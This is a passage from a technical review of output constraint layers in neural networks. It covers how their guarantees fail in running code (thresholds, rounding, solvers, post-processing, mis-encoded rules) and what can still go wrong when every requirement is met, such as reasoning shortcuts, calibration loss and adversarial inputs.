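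*Homogeneous Linear Inequality Constraints for Neural Network Activations* (2019) reports an older experiment with the opposite result. Networks had to find the point nearest to an image within a set defined by linear inequalities. Projection after ordinary training came within 1% of the best possible solution, while building the inequalities into the network's parametrisation came within 9%. This task is ideal for later projection because the unconstrained network only has to copy the image, and projecting the copy gives the nearest point.

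These results suggest that adding the layer after training should generally work well if the loss measures distance to a known answer in the same way as the projection does. With other losses, the best permitted output may be far from the one that an unconstrained network learns.

Training through a layer also changes the raw outputs, sometimes for the worse. For an SPL, this follows from the formula for the loss:

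−ln p(y | x) = −ln q(y | x) + ln Z(x)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The soft penalty is −ln Z(x), so training through the SPL subtracts the soft penalty from the ordinary loss. The network is penalized less for giving probability to invalid answers, because the layer will remove them. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that using constrained prediction during training changes the objective in the opposite direction from a soft penalty.

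According to Wang and colleagues, a soft penalty narrows the gap between training and test performance by ruling out models that break the requirements, but it can also favour a less accurate model that breaks them less. The net effect on accuracy can be unpredictable. When Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues added a loss for invalid predictions on unlabelled examples, accuracy rose by about 5 points on the Medical dataset with half of the training examples unlabelled, but fell by about 70 points on Genbase with 90% unlabelled.

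A developer might want to train through a layer and then remove it to save time. When CASPER's layer was removed after training, invalid routes were about as common as with an ordinary network. *DAE-HardNet* (2025), a paper on enforcing physical equations, reports a much better result, with raw and corrected outputs that differed by only about 10⁻⁶ after training through its projection layer. The paper suggests that one could drop the layer at prediction time, which would save most of the computation. But this measurement doesn't rule out a larger violation on a new input once the layer is gone.

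## When does the mathematical guarantee fail in running code?

The proofs in the previous sections describe mathematical functions, but a deployed system runs a program that may differ from them. The guarantee carries over to the program only if these premises hold:

- The system reads the labels at the threshold for which the developer built the layer.
- The layer's arithmetic is exact, and no score lies exactly on the threshold.
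- If the layer contains a solver, the solver reaches a valid output before it stops.
- Nothing changes the output after the layer.
- Every input has at least one valid output.
- The software enforces the formula that the developer intended.

### Changing the threshold

CCN(h) and CCN+ normally score "not A" as one minus the score of A, which guarantees that the rules hold only at a threshold of 0.5. For example, the rule "vehicle and not car → other vehicle" might apply to raw scores of 0.9 for "vehicle", 0.6 for "car" and 0.2 for "other vehicle". The rule's condition scores min(0.9, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4, so the layer raises "other vehicle" to 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the program outputs "vehicle" and "car", which satisfies the rule. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the program outputs only "vehicle", which breaks the rule.

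The two-segment negation that Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz define for other thresholds prevents this. At a threshold of 0.7, it gives "not car" a score of about 0.74, so the layer raises "other vehicle" to 0.74 and the program reports it.

Lowering the threshold is just as risky. Suppose CCN+ receives scores of 0.9 for "traffic light", 0.4 for "red", 0.1 for "yellow" and 0.35 for "green", and processes them in that order. It leaves "red" at 0.4 and raises "green" to 0.6 because a traffic light must have a colour. With a threshold of 0.5, the program reports a green light, but with a threshold of 0.3, it reports a light that is both red and green.

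Developers often tune thresholds after training, sometimes separately for each class. They can do so safely by rescaling the raw scores before the layer so that each chosen threshold becomes 0.5, then always applying a threshold of 0.5 to the layer's output.

### Ties

CCN(h) reports a label only if its score is strictly above the threshold. If "car" scores exactly 0.5 in the example above, "not car" also scores 0.5, and so does "other vehicle" after the correction. The program again reports only "vehicle".

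Reporting labels that score 0.5 or more would fix this case but break others. Suppose the clause is "not red, or not green", and "red" scores 0.5 and "green" 0.9. CCN+ lowers "green" to 0.5, so the program would report both labels, which the clause forbids.

Exact ties are more common in low-precision number formats. For example, bfloat16, which many AI chips use, rounds every score between about 0.499 and 0.502 to exactly 0.5. A developer can avoid ties by converting the raw scores to 0 or 1 before applying the rules. This gives the same labels when there are no ties, but the program no longer has corrected scores.

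### Rounding inside the layer

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In the standard model that *TAO* (2025) describes, each basic operation gives the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ. For the common format float32, the magnitude of δ is at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The model excludes numbers too large or too small for the format.

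Rounding errors in the network before the output layer don't break the guarantee, because they only change the raw output, and the layer has to handle any raw output. But rounding errors can invalidate proofs about a whole network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's operations, and used them to make every verifier they tested give wrong results.

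*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a formally verified program for certifying that small changes to an image can't change its class. For ordinary networks, the program issued false certificates only for minuscule changes. Murray then added a million to each value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the next layer. This would have changed almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and a search found counterexamples for 24 of them.

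Large numbers can cause the same problem inside a constraint layer. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 5 and the raw output is 100,000,000. The projection formula first computes the violation, 99,999,995. Numbers of this size are 8 apart in float32, so the computer rounds this to 99,999,992. Subtracting that from the raw output gives 8, which is above the limit. Projecting again gives 5. Taking the minimum of the raw output and 5 would have given 5 in one step, because a minimum only copies one of two stored numbers. C-HMCNN's maximum layer is safe for the same reason.

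An SPL can fail when the network is very confident. The sigmoid function never reaches 1 in theory, but in float32 the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1. If "red" and "green" must not appear together but both get this value, the total probability of the valid labellings becomes 0 instead of about 0.000000004. The layer then divides 0 by 0. Computing with logarithms of probabilities avoids this.

Rounding can also cause a layer to violate a strict inequality. If y must be greater than 5, a layer might return 5 plus a margin of 0.0000001, but float32 rounds this to 5. The correctness theorem for CASPER lets the margin shrink to zero, but in running code the margin must be large enough that rounding doesn't remove it.

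An equation can fail a check just because the layer and the checker add its terms in different orders. In float64, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The checker therefore needs a tolerance when the orders differ.

### Solvers that stop early

A closed-form correction has only rounding errors. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025), for example, reports that a projection formula satisfied four linear equations on nine outputs up to numerical precision.

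An iterative solver adds an error that depends on when it stops. *Pinet* states that the output of its projection layer always lies in the feasible set. This is true of the exact projection, but Goertzen and colleagues point out that the layer computes it by alternating between projections onto simpler sets. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds generally leaves a small violation.

*Only Project Once* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2026) reports that its repair procedure can reduce constraint violations to machine precision if it runs for enough steps. The paper also reports results for FSNet, a repair method that has a convergence theorem. On a system of curved equations with a single valid output for each input, FSNet still produced feasible outputs for only 51% of test samples on average.

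"Feasible" in that comparison means within a tolerance, typically 0.001 or 0.0001. Whether such an error matters depends on the units, since 0.001 is a millimetre if the output is in metres and a metre if it is in kilometres.

### Changes after the layer

A valid output can become invalid when another part of the system processes it. Suppose a layer ensures that three doses add up to at most 10 milligrams, and it returns 3.36, 3.36 and 3.28, which add up to exactly 10. If the display rounds each dose to one decimal place, it shows 3.4, 3.4 and 3.3, which add up to 10.1.

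Recalibration adjusts scores to better match observed frequencies. Suppose the maximum layer gives both "stomach" and its parent, "gastrointestinal system", a score of 0.6, and a separate calibration curve for each class changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the program reports only "stomach". Using the same increasing curve for both classes would preserve their order. A filter that hides very general labels could also leave "stomach" without its parent.

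Unit conversion is a common risk because many networks predict standardised values, which measure how many standard deviations a number is from its column's average. Suppose the maximum haemoglobin reading must be no lower than the minimum. The maximum has an average of 14 and a standard deviation of 1, and the minimum has an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. If the layer returns 2.5 for both, the standardised values meet the requirement, but the converted values violate it because the maximum is 14 + 2.5 = 16.5 and the minimum is 12 + 2 × 2.5 = 17.

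The developer should either convert the values before the layer or write the requirement in the converted units. In *SLP-ProbHard*, Bekele and D'Oria (2026) avoided the problem in two of their river-flow tests by dividing every flow by the same number, which preserves the relations between differences.

### Absorbing errors with a margin

If the developer knows how large an error can get, the layer can enforce a stricter requirement that leaves room for it. Rounding to one decimal place changes each dose by at most 0.05, so the total can rise by at most 0.15. The layer should therefore enforce a limit of 9.85. Projection then gives 3.31, 3.31 and 3.23, which the display shows as 3.3, 3.3 and 3.2, for a total of 9.8.

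More generally, suppose the requirement is a · y ≤ b and each output can be off by at most e. The weighted sum a · y can then be off by at most e times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the developer subtracts that amount from b.

A margin requires a proven bound on the error, which a test like the one in HardNet++ can't provide. A margin can also leave no valid output. If the total dose had to lie between 9.9 and 10, a margin of 0.15 on both sides would require it to be at least 10.05 and at most 9.85.

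If the requirement is an equation, the program can instead round all the values but one and calculate the last from the others. For example, three equal shares of 100% each round to 33.3%, which adds up to 99.9%. Setting the last share to 100% minus the other two makes it 33.4% and corrects the total.

### Contradictory requirements

If the requirements contradict one another, no layer can satisfy them, but some layers would still return an ordinary-looking answer. Suppose one requirement is y ≥ 3 and another is y ≤ 1. The clamping formula min(U, max(L, x)) then returns 1 for every raw output x.

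A satisfiability check before deployment prevents this. If the requirements are written as clauses, a standard solver either finds a valid labelling or proves that none exists. Compilation can also reveal the problem. The compiler that Konathala and colleagues describe returns a warning flag instead of a layer. The developer has to repeat the check after every edit to the requirements. If the requirements depend on the input, the check has to cover every possible input.

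### Enforcing the wrong formula

A satisfiability check can't detect requirements that are consistent but wrong. A PiShield file identifies outputs only by position, and the traffic-light file of Stoian and colleagues is written for the order traffic light, red, yellow, green. If the network lists its labels alphabetically, `y_0` means "green" and `y_2` means "traffic light". The layer then allows a traffic light to be both red and yellow. Counting the allowed labellings wouldn't reveal the error either, because the mistake only swaps the names of the labels and the file still allows 11 of the 16 labellings.

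Parsers, compilers and other tools can introduce similar errors. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong array shapes, mismatched preprocessing and faulty conversions between number formats among the common bugs in machine-learning software. It also warns that some export tools record only the operations performed in one run. If a layer corrects only invalid outputs and the raw output in the recorded run is valid, the exported program may not contain the correction.

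Developers can catch many of these errors by testing the exported system on raw outputs that they know violate the requirements. For the traffic light, one test should use a raw output with red and yellow on together.

### Checking every final output

An independent check can catch errors that the developer didn't anticipate. It should examine the output after all later processing, in its final units. Ideally, a different programmer should write the check from the original requirements, using label names instead of positions, so that it doesn't repeat the layer's mistakes. Checking an output is usually much easier than correcting one. For ROAD-R, the check only has to go through 243 clauses.

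The check must also handle the value NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing 0 by 0. Any comparison with NaN using <, >, ≤ or ≥ is false. A program that rejects an output if "violation > tolerance" therefore accepts an output whose violation is NaN. Accepting an output only if "violation ≤ tolerance" prevents this.

The system also needs a defined fallback for outputs that fail the check. A classifier might return a stored valid answer or refer the case to a person. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a monitor checks each action of a driving controller, and a fallback controller replaces any action that fails. The fallback must itself be valid for the current input, because an action such as braking isn't always safe.

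Records of failed checks would also help researchers. No one seems to have published measurements of how often constraint layers fail in deployed systems because of changed thresholds, later processing or wrongly encoded requirements.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. No constraint layer published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have a proof of its complete implementation that was checked this way, but several projects have verified related components.

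Runtime monitors for controllers come closest. The monitor for the driving controller can use VeriPhy, which generates verified code with provably correct machine arithmetic. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) similarly extracts shields from controllers proved safe, such as one that stops a train before the end of its permitted track.

*Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) presents tools that prove that a compiled circuit has the same meaning as the logical formula it was compiled from. On most test formulas, the verified checker took at most four times as long as an unverified one. The tools work only with the output of the D4 compiler and don't verify the neural-network software that would use the circuit.

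*GradSTL* (2025) and *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) use the proof assistant Isabelle to verify training losses for requirements on sequences. Isabelle then generates code from the verified definitions, and in *GradSTL*, PyTorch calls this code during training. A verified loss is still a soft penalty, so the trained network can break the requirements. But developers could try verifying a constraint layer the same way.

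Even then, some of the running software would probably remain unverified. George and colleagues let developers define, run and verify a network in the proof assistant Lean, but don't verify the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. Murray used the proof assistant Rocq to prove the theory behind a new certifier, but the experiments used separate, unverified Python code. C-HMCNN's maximum layer would be a good layer to verify first, because it uses only a fixed table and a maximum, and neither introduces rounding errors.

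## What can still be wrong when every requirement is met?

A constraint layer can work as intended and still return a wrong answer, because requirements only describe which outputs are possible. On the 30-by-30 Warcraft maps, for instance, all of CASPER's routes were valid but only 12.1% were optimal.

### Satisfying the rules by predicting nothing

A classifier that never reports any label satisfies every hierarchy constraint, because a rule such as "stomach implies gastrointestinal system" can be violated only when "stomach" is reported. Similarly, each of the four traffic-light clauses contains "not traffic light", so a detector that never reports a traffic light has a violation rate of zero on them.

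According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), a model may learn during training to satisfy "P implies Q" by never predicting P. This risk is greatest when few examples have labels and the rules provide most of the supervision.

Training with the soft penalty can lower P's score faster than it raises Q's. Suppose an unlabelled image gets a probability of 0.6 for P and 0.3 for Q. The penalty is −ln(1 − 0.6 × 0.7), and its gradient is about 0.29 for P's score before the sigmoid and −0.22 for Q's. With independent probabilities, P's score falls faster than Q's rises whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1, which is typical of rare labels.

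On labelled examples, the ordinary loss counteracts this effect by penalizing every label the network misses. A violation rate still means little without a measure of how often the rules apply. If 10% of images contain a traffic light but the system reports one in only 1% of them, it can easily comply perfectly with the traffic-light rules.

### What the requirements leave out

The traffic-light clauses also permit "red and green, but no traffic light". Three more clauses would exclude such answers:

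- not red, or traffic light
- not yellow, or traffic light
- not green, or traffic light

The new clauses reduce the feasible set from 11 labellings to four, which are no labels at all or a traffic light with exactly one colour. They also change how the layer corrects errors. With raw scores of 0.9 for "traffic light", 0.7 for "red", 0.1 for "yellow" and 0.6 for "green", CCN+ output "red, green" when it set the value of "traffic light" last. With the new clauses, compilation derives "not red, or not green", so the layer lowers "green" to 0.3. "Traffic light" ends at 0.7, and the program outputs a red traffic light.

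Whether the new clauses are correct depends on what the labels mean. If the annotators also used "red" for brake lights, the first new clause would forbid a correct description of a brake light.

An output layer can't check whether the requirements are correct or complete, because it receives only the finished formulas. Buleshnyi and colleagues note that the rules in existing datasets come either from experts or from the data. Experts can forget to write down what seems obvious to them, and rules extracted from data can turn a coincidence into a requirement. When Giunchiglia and colleagues submitted their manifesto, a reviewer asked them to support the claim that requirements in any field can be obtained from its existing knowledge, and they added references.

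Requirements can do harm even when they are true. Stoian and colleagues warn that someone generating synthetic tables could choose requirements that help recover records from private training data.

A developer can look for missing requirements by listing the feasible set and asking an expert which members are impossible. This is easy with 11 labellings, but ROAD-R permits almost five million, so the expert would have to judge a random sample. If 300 random valid labellings all make sense, the developer can be 95% confident that under 1% of the feasible set is nonsense. The network might still produce those nonsensical labellings often, so the expert should also review a sample of the system's outputs.

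### Rules with real exceptions

Suppose a network breaks a rule on 30 of 1,000 images. Ten of those 30 are exceptions to the rule, and the network is right about them. A constraint layer makes those ten answers wrong, and it can correct at most the other 20. If it corrects fewer than ten, accuracy falls.

If the system can recognise the exception, the developer can write it into the rule. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) simulates an ambulance that should follow the ordinary traffic rules except in an emergency, when alternative rules let it cross red lights.

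Such exceptions are easy to get wrong. The formula printed in the paper puts "not emergency" in front of both sets of rules, so both would apply in normal traffic and neither in an emergency. A later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), seems to swap the two cases. These slips are probably in the text and not in the experiments, but a layer would enforce either formula as written.

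If the system can't recognise the exception, the developer can use a soft penalty instead or drop the rule, as the ROAD-R researchers did with "Pedestrians should cross at crossings".

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Some networks have to learn labels that are missing from the training data. For example, a network may learn to read two handwritten digits from images labeled only with their sum. A fixed program adds the digits that the network predicts, so the predicted sum always matches the predicted digits.

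The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a training set with two examples. Images of 4 and 5 have the sum 9, and images of 3 and 2 have the sum 5. A network can get both sums right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Given images of 4 and 2, it then answers 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 6.

Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four images fit the data, and only one is correct. Additional information about each pair reduces the number:

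| What the training data give for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Swapping 4 with 5 or 2 with 3 changes neither the sum nor the product, so the two together still allow incorrect readings, contrary to the overview's claim. The overview's other suggestion, adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the original sums, does fix the meaning of all four images.

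Researchers call these wrong readings "reasoning shortcuts". In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define one as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but gives the internal symbols, or concepts, the wrong meanings. More training examples of the same kind don't help, because the wrong solution fits them as well as the right one does.

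The same problem can arise in driving. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the training data record only whether it should stop. The network can label pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. But if an ambulance uses this network and is allowed to cross red lights when no pedestrian is present, it could drive on towards a person the network has labelled a red light.

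### How often this happens

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues first tested training sets that contained every combination of concepts. The tasks were to add two digits and to decide whether an odd number of three yes-or-no symbols were true. Depending on the method, between 82.9% and 100% of the networks that solved a task almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. For example, a network that sees both digits together can swap them without changing the sum. When the researchers made each network process the digits or symbols separately, the share fell to zero.

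Processing the digits separately was not enough when the training data lacked some combinations. In another addition task, the data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. As a result, the networks could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right.

The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The table shows F1 scores, with 100 as a perfect result. Logic Tensor Networks, a method new to this comparison, train networks with fuzzy logic:

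| Task and method | Final answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Digit sums, soft penalty | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Digit sums, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog trained with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

DeepProbLog guarantees that its answers comply with the rules, so its low concept scores are direct evidence that compliance doesn't ensure that the concepts have their intended meanings. On the driving images, low scores can also reflect ordinary recognition errors, since even a network trained only on the concept labels scored just 60.3.

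Bortolotti and colleagues built a larger collection of such tasks, called rsbench. Its synthetic driving task includes the ambulance scenario, which tests the trained systems under rules they haven't seen. Two of the five systems use the rules directly. The concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and then applies a learned formula, and it received about 700 examples with labels for some concepts. The last two systems are an ordinary network and one based on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Here a perfect score is 1:

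| System | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP-based network | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Every system did worse under the new rules, but systems with worse concepts didn't consistently drop more. The CLIP-based network had the lowest concept score and the smallest drop. The last two systems' scores aren't fully comparable with the others, because their concepts were extracted after training with a method that can add noise.

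### Checking the rules in advance

A developer can look for shortcuts before training by using rsbench, software that counts the readings that fit a task. For three yes-or-no symbols and a complete training set, it finds 6 readings if the answer is whether all three are true, and 24 if the answer is whether an odd number are true.

These totals appear to include the correct reading. The 6 readings correspond to the possible orders of three symbols. The second task allows four times as many because switching any two symbols between true and false doesn't change whether the number of true symbols is odd. With only one training example, that task has 192 readings.

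*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a program that checks whether the rules allow only the intended reading. In its example, four images show 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last digits must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. If every image must also have a different digit, eight readings satisfy the rules.

Fixing the second image as 1 leaves two readings, because the third image must then be 2 and only the first and last can still swap digits. The paper reports four, which would be correct if images could share a digit.

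Rules can leave the meanings of symbols ambiguous even when no two symbols can be swapped. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2 in a cycle, and the rules specify only which symbol follows which. Swapping any two symbols breaks the order, but moving all three one step along the cycle preserves it. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the rules fix every meaning is coNP-complete. One alternative reading shows that they don't, but nobody knows a fast general method for proving that no alternative exists. Finding the smallest set of additional rules that removes the ambiguity is NP-hard.

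### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable remedy is to label the concepts themselves. But in the worst case, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts, because it can fit the labelled combinations and misclassify the concepts in the rest. With prototypes, the developer labels only a few examples of each concept, and the network classifies new inputs by their distance from the average of those examples in its internal representation. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports very good results with few labels, but its theoretical result assumes that examples of each concept form clusters.

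Training on several tasks at once can also rule out wrong meanings, as in the digit table. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained only to add got practically no digits right, while networks trained to add and multiply got concept scores between 98.3 and 99.8. This approach requires a second task with the right structure and the data to train on it.

Adding rules helps when they break a symmetry. For example, a rule that red and green lights can't both be present makes it harder to confuse pedestrians with red lights, if the data include pedestrians near green lights. But a developer can't add a rule to arithmetic without changing the task.

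Another remedy, which needs no labels, is to train the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts. This prevents it from merging two digits into one symbol but not from swapping them. Processing objects separately also needs no labels, but it requires a way to isolate the objects and can still leave shortcuts. For example, if the task is to decide whether two yes-or-no symbols differ, a network that reads yes as no and no as yes always gives the right answer.

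The overview lists four remedies tested on BDD-OIA, including labels for the concepts, and none of them prevented all shortcuts there. Many of the labels relevant to left turns were wrong on these images.

If shortcuts remain, the network should at least be uncertain about the affected concepts. A method called bears trains five to ten networks so that they learn different shortcuts, then averages their predictions. If one network confuses pedestrians with red lights and another doesn't, the averaged prediction is uncertain about both. A developer can use this uncertainty to see which concepts to label next, although the method doesn't correct them itself.

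### When every label is supervised

Most experiments in the earlier sections gave the network the correct value of every label. The ROAD-R annotations, for instance, mark pedestrians and red lights separately, so the training loss penalises a network for confusing them. The overview suggests that shortcuts plausibly affect C-HMCNN and CCN+ too, but it defines shortcuts for cases where the concepts lack direct supervision.

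Even with complete labels, a network can rely on an accidental clue such as a watermark or the background. Its predictions can then be right throughout the training data but wrong elsewhere. Reasoning shortcuts, a separate problem, become possible again if a developer adds unlabelled examples or intermediate labels that nobody has annotated.

### Corrections that hide a warning

An impossible raw output can indicate that the network doesn't recognise its input. If a layer changes "pedestrian and cyclist" to "pedestrian" without reporting it, users can't tell from the final output that the raw output was impossible.

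In an SPL, the total probability of the valid labellings before correction, Z(x), shows how much probability the layer had to remove. Suppose exactly one of two lights, red and green, must be on. The network gives red a probability of 0.9 and green 0.1 for one image, and 0.99 and 0.9 for another. If the labels are independent, the layer outputs a probability for red of 0.99 for the first image and 0.92 for the second, but Z(x) is 0.82 for the first and only 0.11 for the second. A system can log Z(x) and refer cases with a low value to a person. With other layers, it can log the raw output and the size of the correction.

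A raw violation is a useful warning only if such violations are uncommon on familiar inputs. Suppose 2% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the network breaks a requirement on 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Only about one violation in nine comes from an unfamiliar input. The ROAD-R detectors broke requirements on more than 90% of their ordinary predictions, so an alarm for any violation would sound almost constantly.

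Training through a layer can make the size of its corrections an even weaker signal. Delegation in C-HMCNN, for example, creates violations in the raw output even for images that the network classifies without difficulty. The developer should therefore measure the usual size of corrections on familiar data and look for departures from it. Even then, an unfamiliar input can produce a valid raw output that needs no correction.

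### Are corrected scores still probabilities?

Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that labels with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. A layer can destroy calibration while improving the labels.

In CASPER's colour example, only yellow was allowed, so if the requirement was correct, the probability of yellow was 1, but CASPER gave it only 0.405. The maximum layer can also give too low a score. If a photograph shows either a cat or a dog, each with a probability of 0.5, it certainly shows an animal, but the layer may give "animal" a score of only 0.5.

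An SPL returns probabilities that add up to 1, but they can also be wrong. Suppose again that exactly one of two lights is on, and the network's scores of 0.8 for red and 0.2 for green are calibrated. Multiplying probabilities as if the lights were independent gives 0.64 for "red only" and 0.04 for "green only". This counts the same evidence twice, once from each score, so after rescaling, red has a probability of 0.94, although it is correct in only 80% of such cases.

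Training through the SPL can reduce this problem because the loss then depends on the rescaled probabilities. If the network is already trained, the developer can divide its scores by a fixed number, chosen on separate data, before applying the sigmoid. Dividing by 2 gives exactly 0.8 in this example. This adjustment can't break the requirements because it comes before the layer, whereas recalibrating the layer's output can.

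Even if a network's answers were calibrated, its confidence in the hidden concepts might not be. According to the overview, neurosymbolic networks tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned incorrectly. The bears method, which averages several networks, reduced this overconfidence. NeSyDM, a method that fills in the concepts step by step, matched or improved on bears in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

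### Unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

An attacker who alters an image can't make the system return an invalid output, but can still look for a different valid one.

The size of the change an attacker needs depends partly on the layer. In the traffic-light example, where "red" scores 0.7 and "green" 0.6, a solver that weights each change by the score's distance from 0.5 outputs "red". If the attacker lowers "red" to 0.649 and raises "green" to 0.651, the solver outputs "green" instead. CCN+ would still output "red" if it decides "red" before "green", because the score for "red" is still above 0.5. But with the same order, an attacker could make CCN+ remove a "green" that scores 0.9 just by raising "red" from 0.49 to 0.51.

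A correct constraint layer already guarantees that the output is valid, so verification of the combined system has to cover more than validity. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* examines whether the output can become invalid in driving networks. To rule out the attack on the traffic light, a proof would have to show that the system reports the correct colour for the original image and that the reported colour stays the same for every small change to that image.

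The overview describes a further difficulty for proofs that use learned concepts. To prove that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road, a designer may use a neural network to define "pedestrian" in the formula. If the network misses some pedestrians, the proof doesn't cover them, and if it recognises red lights instead, the proof shows only that the car always stops at red lights.

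### What the next component may assume

If someone proves that a program using the layer's output behaves safely for every member of the feasible set, the combined system is safe in the same respect, provided the software meets the conditions in the previous section. For example, a layer might ensure that three doses add up to at most 10 milligrams. If someone also proves that the pump never delivers more than the doses it receives, the patient gets at most 10 milligrams, however poor the network is.

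The proof must use the requirements as written, even if the programmer remembers them differently. A program might look up the position of the traffic light whenever it receives "red". With the original four clauses, it could receive "red and green" with no traffic light, and the lookup would fail. The three additional clauses would make it safe to assume that "red" always comes with a traffic light.

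Other proofs need the output to describe the world correctly. A proof that the car never crosses a red light might assume that the controller stops whenever the output is "red" and that the output is "red" whenever the light is red. A constraint layer doesn't guarantee the second assumption, because the output "traffic light, green" also meets the requirements, even when the light is red.

Testing can partly substitute for a proof. If the output is correct at 99% of traffic lights, and the controller is safe whenever the output is correct, the car fails at no more than 1% of similar lights. Over 100 lights with independent errors, however, the probability of at least one wrong output is about 63%. The estimate also applies only to lights and conditions like those tested, whereas the proof about the pump covers every input.
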